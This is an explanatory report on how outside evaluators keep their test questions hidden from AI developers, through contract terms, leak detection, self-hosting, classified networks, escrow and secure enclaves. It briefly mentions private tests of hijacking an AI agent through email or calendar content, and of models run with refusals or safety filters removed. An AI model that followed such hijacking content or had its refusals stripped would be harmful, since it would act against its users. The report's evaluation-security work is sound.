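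*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with testers. The excerpts require testers to protect OpenAI's information and to get its approval before publishing work on unreleased models. They also treat whatever a tester produces for OpenAI as OpenAI's confidential information. None of them limits what OpenAI may do with a tester's questions. The full contracts may contain such a limit, but an evaluator negotiating its first agreement can't copy it from the excerpts.

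Industry guidance has the same imbalance. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI developers set up to work on safety, calls on testers to follow strict data-handling protocols, sign confidentiality agreements and control who can see sensitive information. The report places no matching duty on developers to protect the testers' questions. This is understandable, since developers mainly worry that a tester might leak their models, and it fits Bucknall and colleagues' finding that most proposals for secure evaluation protect the developer.

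A promise made only in conversation, as OpenAI's over FrontierMath reportedly was, is weaker still, because there is no text to point to.

### ARC Prize plans for leaks

The *Official Testing Policy* of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, requires every company whose model it tests to agree to zero data retention. ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements where applicable and works with the companies to prevent accidental storage. It still assumes that some questions will eventually leak. Because the tasks reach other companies' servers, it calls them "Semi-Private", and it lets only a small number of trusted parties use its fully private set.

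Under the policy, ARC Prize also doesn't test every model that people submit, partly to limit how many companies see the tasks. Companies that sell access to a model must take in more than $10 million a month to qualify, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has to build a model that works well in general, not just on one benchmark. ARC Prize doesn't give the models web search, because a search query could carry a private task onto the web. But when an open model has no API from its creator, ARC Prize uses another company's servers, so one more company can see the tasks.

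ARC Prize limits the damage from leaks mainly by releasing a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. This is expensive, and it works best when the new version uses a different kind of task, as ARC-AGI-3 did when it replaced single-answer puzzles with interactive games.

ARC Prize also looks for signs of leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model will often do better on those. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check takes almost no extra work because ARC Prize already has both scores, but it can miss a leak or raise a false alarm.

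If each set has 100 tasks and a model gets half of them right, the standard error of each score is 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the gap between the two scores is about 7. If a tenth of the semi-private tasks leak and the model then gets 95% of those right, its score on that set rises by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.50), or 4.5 points. A rise that small can't be distinguished from chance with one model. Comparing many models on the same two sets removes some of the noise, and a leak of half the tasks would be much easier to detect.

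The gap can also narrow without a leak, because a model that scores nearly 100% on both sets will have almost no gap. Whether a leak narrows or widens the gap depends on which set is harder. In ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder, so ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher, and a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap.

Under the policy, ARC Prize allows for these differences when it verifies an open-source entry. It accepts a score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The wide range for ARC-AGI-3 is reasonable given the difference in difficulty, but it also makes a moderate leak harder to detect.

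### Can an evaluator check that the developer kept its promise?

An evaluator can plant marker questions and see whether they turn up later. The most common marker is a canary string, a unique run of random characters that test creators put in each of a test's files. A developer that wants to avoid training on the test can search for the string and remove any file that contains it. An evaluator can put the same string in its API requests, so that if a log ends up in a training dataset by accident, the developer's filter may remove it, provided the developer runs the filter.

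An evaluator can use invented facts to find out whether a developer trained on its questions. Suppose the questions mention 20 imaginary laboratories, each with a door code whose last digit the evaluator picked at random. When the developer releases its next model, the evaluator asks it for the 20 digits. A model that never trained on the questions will get about two right by luck and has roughly a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting eight or more, so a score of eight would be strong evidence that the questions had reached the training data.

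A score of two would prove very little, because a model trained on each door code only once might not reproduce it. The developer could also have removed the invented facts, or trained on reworded questions that left them out. The evaluator also has to wait for a new model, and asking it about the markers reveals which facts they were.

Markers of this kind also can't detect a developer that stored or read the questions without training on them. To detect reading, the evaluator could put a web address in a question that leads to an otherwise unused page on its own server. A visit to the page would suggest that somebody had opened the link. The evaluator would have to make sure the model itself couldn't browse the web, and a careful reader could avoid detection by not opening the link.

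If each developer received a slightly different wording of a question, the evaluator could trace a public leak to the developer it came from. Comparisons between models would be less exact, though, because even small changes in wording can affect the answers.

Some developers now offer customers records of who has looked at their data. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that reports when the company's staff manually view a customer's prompts or responses. Eligible organisations whose data falls under Anthropic's 30-day rule can request the feed, and also have the option of managing their own encryption keys. According to Anthropic, the feed doesn't cover the products that ZDR leaves out, including batch processing and uploaded files, or models on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service.

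This feed would help an evaluator that worries about a curious employee. If the feed showed three views of its nerve-agent questions, the evaluator could ask who looked and why. But Anthropic's own systems produce the entries, so an evaluator that suspects the company itself of hiding access would learn nothing from an empty feed.

An outside auditor could look further by inspecting the settings on the evaluator's account, reading the code that handles requests, and searching the developer's storage for a marker question the evaluator had sent. Such an audit could catch a forgotten log or a backup that ignored the ZDR setting. Showing that no copy existed anywhere would be much harder, because the developer would choose which systems the auditor saw.

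Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the company changes its systems. For example, a company could pass an audit of its logs in March and introduce a new logging tool in April that the audit did not cover.

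ARC Prize set up an outside panel of academics to oversee its testing process, including how it handles hidden tasks. The panel can check whether ARC Prize treats companies fairly and guards its files, but it doesn't inspect the companies' servers to see whether they deleted the tasks.

Penalties can make a promise more credible if someone can detect a breach. ARC Prize says it will investigate suspected violations, and may remove results from its leaderboard, publicly announce the removal, and ban the offender from future tests, permanently in serious cases. Public embarrassment over a headline score could hurt a large developer more than a modest contractual payment would. But ARC Prize would need evidence, and a developer that quietly read the tasks would leave almost none. The threat works best against training on the tasks, which can produce suspicious scores.

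An evaluator that fears the developer will deliberately read the questions should consider whether it would still run the test if it assumed the developer had read them.

### What the EU's Code of Practice forbids

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) has a rule against storing evaluators' questions. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk". When signing opened in summer 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

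Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions. It also forbids signatories to undermine these tests by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs without express permission". This is stricter than a typical ZDR agreement because it makes no exception for text that a safety system has flagged, and it covers analysis as well as storage. Read literally, it requires a developer to get the evaluator's permission before running its usual misuse classifiers on the questions, even if it doesn't save them.

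The developer may be able to get permission to log the questions easily by making it a condition of access, because an evaluator that wants to test the model before release may feel that it has to agree. The appendix doesn't forbid this. It mostly helps the evaluator by making no logging the default, so that the developer has to ask before it logs anything.

Under Appendix 3.4, signatories should give evaluators enough time and computing power, along with adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations, its reasoning, and a version with few or no safeguards. The suggested time for most tests is at least 20 business days. Evaluators are also entitled to relevant information, such as the developer's own test sets and past results. Under these two appendices, the developer may have to show its tests to an evaluator that can refuse to let the developer keep the evaluator's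 tests.

The rule is looser after a model's release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access for continued monitoring. Signatories may access, store and analyse the evaluators' results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they may not train on the inputs or outputs without permission. A developer could therefore read the results of a bioweapons test to improve its safeguards. The Code doesn't explain how to distinguish this from preparing the safeguards for next year's test, and the same engineers might do both.

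The protection also applies only if there is an outside evaluation. A signatory can skip one if the new model is no riskier than an earlier model that counts as safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside testers, though some decline. A fee doesn't necessarily make a tester dependent, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer might not meet the definition, so it couldn't be sure that the ban on storage protected it.

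These provisions give evaluators no way to check the developer's logs. An evaluator that suspected a breach could complain to the EU's AI Office, which has stronger powers to demand documents but would also struggle to prove the breach. Signing the Code doesn't settle whether a developer complies with the Act, so the Office doesn't have to accept a signatory's word.

### When the European Commission runs the test

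Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access through an API or other technical means. The Commission's power to demand access took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 92 doesn't forbid the developer to log the questions. Article 78, on confidentiality, requires officials to protect the information they receive from developers, but it doesn't require developers to protect the Commission's questions.

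It is unclear whether the Code's ban on storage would cover the Commission's own tests. The Commission is independent of the developers, but Appendix 3.5 is about evaluators the developer brings in to test its model, and the Commission would be acting as a regulator. A company under investigation also has more reason than usual to look at the questions. The Commission could avoid the uncertainty by setting terms for handling its questions when it requests access, or by asking for access that doesn't run through the developer's ordinary API.

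For evaluations after release, signatories to the Code can provide access through an API, on the evaluator's premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. API access relies most on the developer's promise about logs.

### Advice to evaluators

Evaluators have received little advice on what to put in a contract. The most relevant guidance from 2026 is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together the AI institutes and similar bodies of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers automatically.

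The guidance recommends keeping a test's questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination. It also tells evaluators to record which company served the model, because providers differ in how they run the model and how long they keep data. An evaluator that followed this advice would notice if it had sent half its questions to the developer under ZDR and half through a cloud company that keeps ordinary logs. But the guidance doesn't recommend ZDR or any other contract term, or suggest how to check that one is being followed.

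Evaluators often try different instructions and settings to get the best performance out of a model, and the results can mislead them if they do this on the same questions they use for the final score. The guidance therefore suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and saving the other 20% to 30% for the final run. This also helps keep the final questions secret. The developer's servers may receive the tuning questions dozens of times over several weeks, but they receive the final questions only once, at the end, when the developer has little time to react.

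This makes the final result less precise. With 400 questions, an evaluator might keep 100 for the final run. If the model gets 40% of them right, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points, twice what it would be with all 400. The guidance's percentages are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a large supply of questions needs a smaller share for tuning. An evaluator could also tune on public questions of the same type, if good ones exist, and send the private ones only when it is ready to report a score.

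## Can the evaluator run the model on its own machines?

When an evaluator runs the model on its own machines, its questions never reach the developer, so it doesn't need a promise about logs. The developer also can't single out the evaluator's traffic or answer with a different model. Trask and colleagues call this solution "trivial" when the developer has published the weights. When it hasn't, the evaluator usually has to let somebody else run the machines, and whoever runs them can usually read the questions.

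| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Who could read the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights on the evaluator's hardware | The evaluator | The evaluator's staff |
| Published weights on rented servers | The evaluator, using a cloud company's hardware | The evaluator's staff and, in principle, the cloud company |
| Closed model on a classified government network | The government or a cleared contractor | People with access to that network |
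| Closed model sold through a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, and the developer if their contract allows it |
| Closed model and private test both held by a third party | The third party | The third party's staff |

### Owning or renting the hardware

To host a published model, an evaluator downloads the weights, loads them onto graphics chips and starts a program that accepts questions and returns answers. The evaluator can disconnect the machines from the internet before loading the test.

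The main obstacle is the model's size. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights, many of them stored in only four bits. At half a byte each, the weights take up at least 800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the weights and have about 300 gigabytes left for the numbers the model works with while answering. If the weights took up 16 bits each, the evaluator would need at least 23 chips.

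If a cloud company charges $4 per chip per hour, the eight-chip server costs about $5,400 a week. A university group could afford that for a short test of written questions. Tests in which the model works for hours on each task, over many attempts, might need several servers for longer.

An evaluator that rents a bare server has to trust the cloud company, which controls the hardware and could in theory copy the questions from memory. This is still much safer than sending the questions to the developer if the cloud company has no interest in the model's score, and an enclave could reduce the remaining risk. Paying a company that already hosts the model and offers it through an API protects the questions less, because they end up in that company's logs instead of the developer's.

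### How the US government tested Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI models, has run several Chinese models on its own cloud-based servers. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It sent no questions to Z.ai's, DeepSeek's or any other company's API for these models.

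CAISI could therefore use private tests without showing them to the Chinese developers. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language and has to pass hidden checks. Others covered malicious cyberattack requests, sensitive biology questions, and attempts to hijack an AI agent through its email or calendar.

Before relying on the scores, CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own results on two public tests, one in science and one in mathematics. This is an easy way to catch a badly configured server without using up any private questions. It can't detect contamination, though, because a model trained on a public test will get the same inflated score on anyone's machines.

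Private tests can lead to a different estimate of a model's capability than the developer's own results. DeepSeek's figures suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at about eight months.

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
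| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the first two public tests but is 16 or 17 points behind on the two that aren't public. Training on public questions could produce that pattern, but the hidden tests are also harder and measure different skills. There is also a 14-point gap on the hacking puzzles, which are public (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of them). The table doesn't establish contamination, but it does show why a government might want a private test it can run without the developer's help.

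CAISI queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud-based API services instead of running them itself, so whoever ran those services received the PortBench tasks. For tests of maximum ability, it used versions with the surrounding safety filters switched off. CAISI doesn't name the services or describe what they store. If an American developer had learned from the tasks, its lead over the Chinese models would look larger than it is. CAISI describes PortBench as uncontaminated, and there is no sign that any developer trained on it. Still, running the Chinese models on its own servers protects the tasks from their developers, while CAISI relies on trust to keep the tasks secret from American developers.

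Grading can also reveal the questions. If an evaluator hosts the model under test but sends the answers to a commercial model for grading, the grader's provider can see much of what the evaluator was trying to hide. To avoid this, the evaluator has to host the grader too. CAISI used AI models to score the answers to its private cyberattack requests, but did not say which models it used or where they ran.

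### Published weights and the product customers use

A self-hosted model may behave differently from the one the developer's customers use. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that form to its own users. The evaluator also has to handle settings that the developer's servers would normally handle. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out instructions that Z.ai had written for such problems.

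Safety filters make a bigger difference. A developer can add filters to its own service, but they don't come with the model's weights. CAISI tested the Chinese models without added filters and warned that tests through an API might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. The self-hosted result is more useful for learning what a criminal could do with GLM-5.2, because a criminal can also download the model and remove its refusals. To learn what Z.ai's service would refuse, the evaluator has to test that service, which means Z.ai receives the questions.

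Hosting the model can also help an evaluator tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the developer's service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese government talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. CAISI ran the weights locally, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers couldn't have been the cause.

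The weights may also arrive too late for an evaluator's warning to affect the release. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). That seems responsible for a model with strong hacking skills, but outside evaluators couldn't download the model during those two weeks unless Z.ai gave them an early copy.

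Government testers faced a similar gap with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only some of their cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they didn't explain. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from one public test of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than for other models. A reasonable guess is that they held back private tests because they couldn't yet host the model, but the reason might have been technical.

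### A closed model on a classified network

Some test questions can't go to a developer's ordinary API under any contract. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal information useful for building a nuclear weapon. To test this properly, its experts need to use classified knowledge, and even the wording of a question could reveal a secret.

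The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. On a top-secret network, questions don't pass through the developer's normal logs, and people without clearance can't read them. Anthropic's post on nuclear safeguards mentions only "a secure environment", so it is unclear who administered the machines or whether any cleared Anthropic employees could see the tests.

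Anthropic still needed to learn something from the tests to fix problems. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff tested its models for a year and then listed signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than, say, nuclear medicine. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

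To check the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated new ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Using artificial prompts kept the NNSA's secrets from Anthropic and Anthropic's real customer conversations from the NNSA.

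The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying, leaving around 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. This matters because most real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. After Anthropic deployed the classifier on real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

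Anthropic wrote the prompts for this second stage itself and adjusted the classifier in response to the results, so the stage was not a confidential test. The NNSA's own questions stayed secret, but Anthropic could build its defences only from a sanitised summary of the findings. The classifier might therefore miss the most worrying failures if they depended on details that the NNSA couldn't declassify.

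Few other evaluators could copy this arrangement. It requires a network that the developer trusts with its model, staff with security clearances, and usually the involvement of a government in whose territory the developer operates. A nonprofit would have these only if a government provided them.

### A closed model through a cloud company

Amazon and Google sell access to closed models from some other developers through their own clouds. An evaluator can use such a service without persuading the developer to hand over anything. The cloud company runs the model under its own data retention rules. Whether the developer can also see the questions, for example when a safety filter flags one, depends on the cloud company's agreement with the developer. The evaluator should ask about this before sending any questions.

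Testing the model on a cloud company's servers helps if the developer under test is the party most likely to misuse the questions. But the cloud company may also develop models. Google makes Gemini, so an evaluator that tests Claude on Google's cloud gives its questions to one of Anthropic's competitors. If the evaluator later tests Gemini with the same questions, Google will already have them. Google and Amazon have also both invested in Anthropic, so neither is an obviously neutral host.

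The evaluator also has less control than it would on a rented server. It can't inspect the weights or confirm which version is running, and the cloud company can still see which account is sending the questions.

### Why developers won't hand over the weights

The simplest arrangement for a closed model would be for the developer to give the evaluator a copy. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights unencrypted in order to protect a benchmark. They say many evaluators get direct access to weights for other work, such as studying a model's internal activity, but this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. Trask and colleagues were presenting an alternative to sharing weights, so they had some reason to stress how rare it is, but they include staff from Google, a government institute and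 two testing organisations, who would probably know of an exception. The NNSA's work may come close to one, depending on who controlled the weights on that network.

Developers have several reasons to refuse to give evaluators a model's weights. Training a model is very expensive, and a competitor who obtained the weights could skip that expense. The weights are also easy to copy. A model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 800 gigabytes, would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 11 minutes.

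The weights can be dangerous as well as valuable. A developer that detects misuse through its API can block the account, and it can tighten its filters when someone finds a way around them. Neither measure works against someone who has the weights. A thief could remove the model's refusals and use it for cyberattacks, and the developer could not take it back.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks from outside testing, based on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. The risks include theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the test ends. The project, which Google supported, covers only closed models and testers outside government. The list applies most strongly to an evaluator that holds a copy of the model. A developer can close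 an evaluator's account when a test ends, but it has to trust the evaluator to delete a copy.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, arguing that developers can probably manage the risks of deeper access with safeguards that other industries already use, such as screened staff, temporary accounts, records of every action, and supervised rooms on the company's premises. They also suggest letting evaluators study a model's internals through a restricted API that never releases the weights. These are good protections against an evaluator stealing a model, but most of them leave the evaluator's questions on the developer's servers.

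Developers can give evaluators extensive access to a model without handing over its weights. For example, Anthropic has given British and American government testers versions of its models with no protections, along with descriptions of its safeguards and their known weaknesses. This let the testers examine the models much more thoroughly than an ordinary customer could.

An evaluator hosting a closed frontier model would need to protect it about as well as the developer does, since a thief will choose the easier target. That means security staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour, background checks on everyone with access, and machines cut off from the internet. The evaluator would also need engineers who can run an unfamiliar model. The developer's inference code, the software that runs the model, may be a trade secret and may rely on chips the evaluator doesn't have. The developer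 would have to lend its own engineers.

Short testing periods make this harder. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Getting the model to run correctly could take an evaluator that long, particularly if it had no public scores to check its setup against. A large government institute might manage with early notice and a permanent secure facility, but a small nonprofit could have to spend more on guarding the weights than on the evaluation itself.

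### Giving both the model and the test to a third party

If the developer and the evaluator don't trust each other, the developer could send its model, and the evaluator its questions, to an escrow organisation they both trust. The organisation would run the test on a secure cluster, report the score and delete everything. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, does something similar when competitors submit a model and get back a score on data they can't see. But most Kaggle competitors have far less to lose from a leak than a frontier developer does.

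One well-funded escrow organisation could serve many evaluators, so each wouldn't need its own vault, and it could keep a permanent team that knew how to run each developer's models. No frontier developer is publicly known to have sent its weights to such an organisation. Holding several companies' models would make it a very attractive target, and a single break-in could expose all of them. Developers might also have to adapt their software to the organisation's machines for every release.

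Alternatively, an inspector could go to the developer's data centre, set up an isolated server, load the questions and make sure that nobody kept the logs. This avoids moving the weights, but the developer's engineers built the equipment and would understand it much better than the inspector. The inspector might find a log that a careless developer had forgotten, but probably wouldn't find a copying program that a dishonest developer had hidden.

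Escrow also adds people who can read the questions. This hardly matters for a mathematics test, but an evaluator with questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, for example, would have to trust the escrow organisation's staff with them. A government with secure buildings and security-cleared employees could run the organisation. American developers might accept an escrow run by their own government, though some would worry about officials keeping a copy of the model, and a developer from a rival country would almost certainly refuse.

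## How can an enclave hide both the questions and the model?

An enclave can replace an escrow organisation, and it has no staff who could read the files. The developer sends the enclave its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. The processor decrypts both inside a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read, runs the test and releases the results. The enclave's keys disappear when it shuts down.

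Both sides still have to trust that the company running the machine and the manufacturer of its chips won't conspire. Trask and colleagues point out that the two companies could read the data or fake the results, but only by working together. A user who thinks they have too little to gain from conspiring can rely on the enclave.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Intel and AMD burn unique secret numbers into each processor that supports enclaves. The processor uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public key. Anyone can use these to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secrets leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to issue certificates, an impostor could produce valid signatures for a machine with no protection.

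The processor creates a new memory key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. Large language models usually run on graphics chips, so Nvidia has added a confidential mode that extends the protection to those chips and encrypts the data travelling between them and the processor.

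Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the questions, but the software inside the enclave can read them. If that software allows remote logins, an administrator could log in and change it. A program that nobody outside has examined could copy the questions and send them out. Enclaves therefore run a minimal operating system that disables remote login, keyboard and screen, and tightly limits what programs can send out. Before sending anything, the evaluator needs evidence that the enclave is running this software.

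The evidence comes from a process called measurement. The enclave's software loads in layers, from the firmware up through the operating system to the application. Before each layer starts, the layer below calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The processor puts these hashes in an attestation report and signs it. The cloud company can't forge the signature because it doesn't have the private key.

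A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. If the software's developers publish the source code, and it always compiles to exactly the same file (a "reproducible build"), anyone can compile it and work out the expected hash. An evaluator without programmers can ask an auditor to do this. One honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substituted version by publishing the result.

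Each party then checks the report for itself before releasing any data:

- It checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
- It compares every hash with the value it expects.
- It sends the enclave a random number beforehand and makes sure that the report contains it, so that nobody can reuse an old report from a machine they have since altered.
- It sends its data through a connection secured with a key that the enclave created at startup and included in the report. Otherwise, a cheat could pass on a genuine enclave's report while collecting the questions on an ordinary server.

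Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because Intel and AMD keep the source code secret. Trask and colleagues accept this because users already have to trust the manufacturer, which signs the report. The signing key depends on the version of this code, so an evaluator can refuse machines running an outdated version. Trask and colleagues add that every customer's processor runs the same closed code, so a cloud company can't use it to target one evaluator.

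### Hiding code as well as data

Two parties can use an enclave to compute something together if both can read the program. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. Each checks that the enclave is running that program, then sends in their balance.

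An AI test is harder because the developer's inference code can reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's grading code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Each side therefore has reason to keep its code private, but neither can safely send its secrets to a program it can't read.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code and restricting what the hidden parts can do. A program consists of functions, which can be broken into smaller functions until the pieces are too simple to contain a trade secret. A language model's answer comes from a long series of operations such as multiplying and adding tables of numbers. Public libraries such as PyTorch provide these operations, so the developer only needs to hide which ones it uses and in what order.

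The two sides therefore agree on a list of functions that the developer's hidden code may call. The list can include matrix addition, for example, but nothing that opens a network connection or writes data where another program could send it out. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the code calls only permitted functions. The evaluator receives the redacted code along with signed evidence that it passed this check. The evidence shows that the code can't send the test questions anywhere, without revealing what the code does.

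The evaluator's grading code needs a stricter list of allowed functions, because the evaluator receives the results. A dishonest evaluator could copy some of the model's weights with ordinary arithmetic and report them as scores. Trask and colleagues would allow only functions that can't leak the model's secrets, but they don't list those functions. The developer could also limit the size of the results. If each run released at most 1,000 four-byte numbers, an evaluator would need 20 million runs to copy an 80-gigabyte model.

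### The 2024 trial with a stand-in model

OpenMined tested an early version of this arrangement in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. (The H100 is an Nvidia graphics chip, the first to support enclaves.) The test used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's confidential model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's private test.

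Each organisation kept its files on its own servers and published a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher at either organisation could write a test using the mock files, then submit the code with rules for how the enclave could use the real files. Both organisations then read the code, checked the enclave's attestation report and approved the run. The enclave, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, fetched the real files, ran the model, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

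The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest of the time writing and approving the computation, even though the test had only five rows and neither side was risking a real secret.

In the trial, both organisations could read all the code, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. That was harmless with GPT-2, but Anthropic would not want to reveal the architecture of its own models. Redacted code is meant to keep it hidden.

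### The Google DeepMind pilots of 2026

The first tests with real secrets on both sides used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies. Its founder, Brundage, describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that plans to run pilot audits but doesn't mainly aim to be an auditor. The other evaluator was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

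AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Suppliers wrote the prompts under strict confidentiality agreements. People from AVERI had helped define the hazards in MLCommons' working groups, but MLCommons did not share the prompts widely with those groups.

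Trask and colleagues describe seven steps for a test of this kind:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed report.
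4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to work with. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real files and its code, with redactions if it wants them.
6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, with evidence that the hidden parts call only permitted functions, and decides whether to approve it.
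7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both parties, as they have agreed.

AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 chip. Inside the enclave, the model's software received the questions through a channel between programs on the same machine, so the questions didn't have to cross a network there. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff evaluated. AILuminate normally uses specially trained AI models for grading. Trask and colleagues don't say whether AVERI's staff read every answer themselves or used software to help.

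Their technical report also doesn't give the model's scores, the number of prompts, the running time or the measured loss of speed. It describes the AILuminate prompts only as a "selection". The scores aren't needed to show that two organisations can run a test this way, but without the other figures, an institute can't estimate how long its own test would take or what it would cost.

Trask and colleagues claim their pilot was a "world first" only in combining one organisation's confidential frontier-class model with another's confidential benchmark. MLCommons' MedPerf project had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models inside the same Google service, and the 2024 trial had used enclaves to test a language model.

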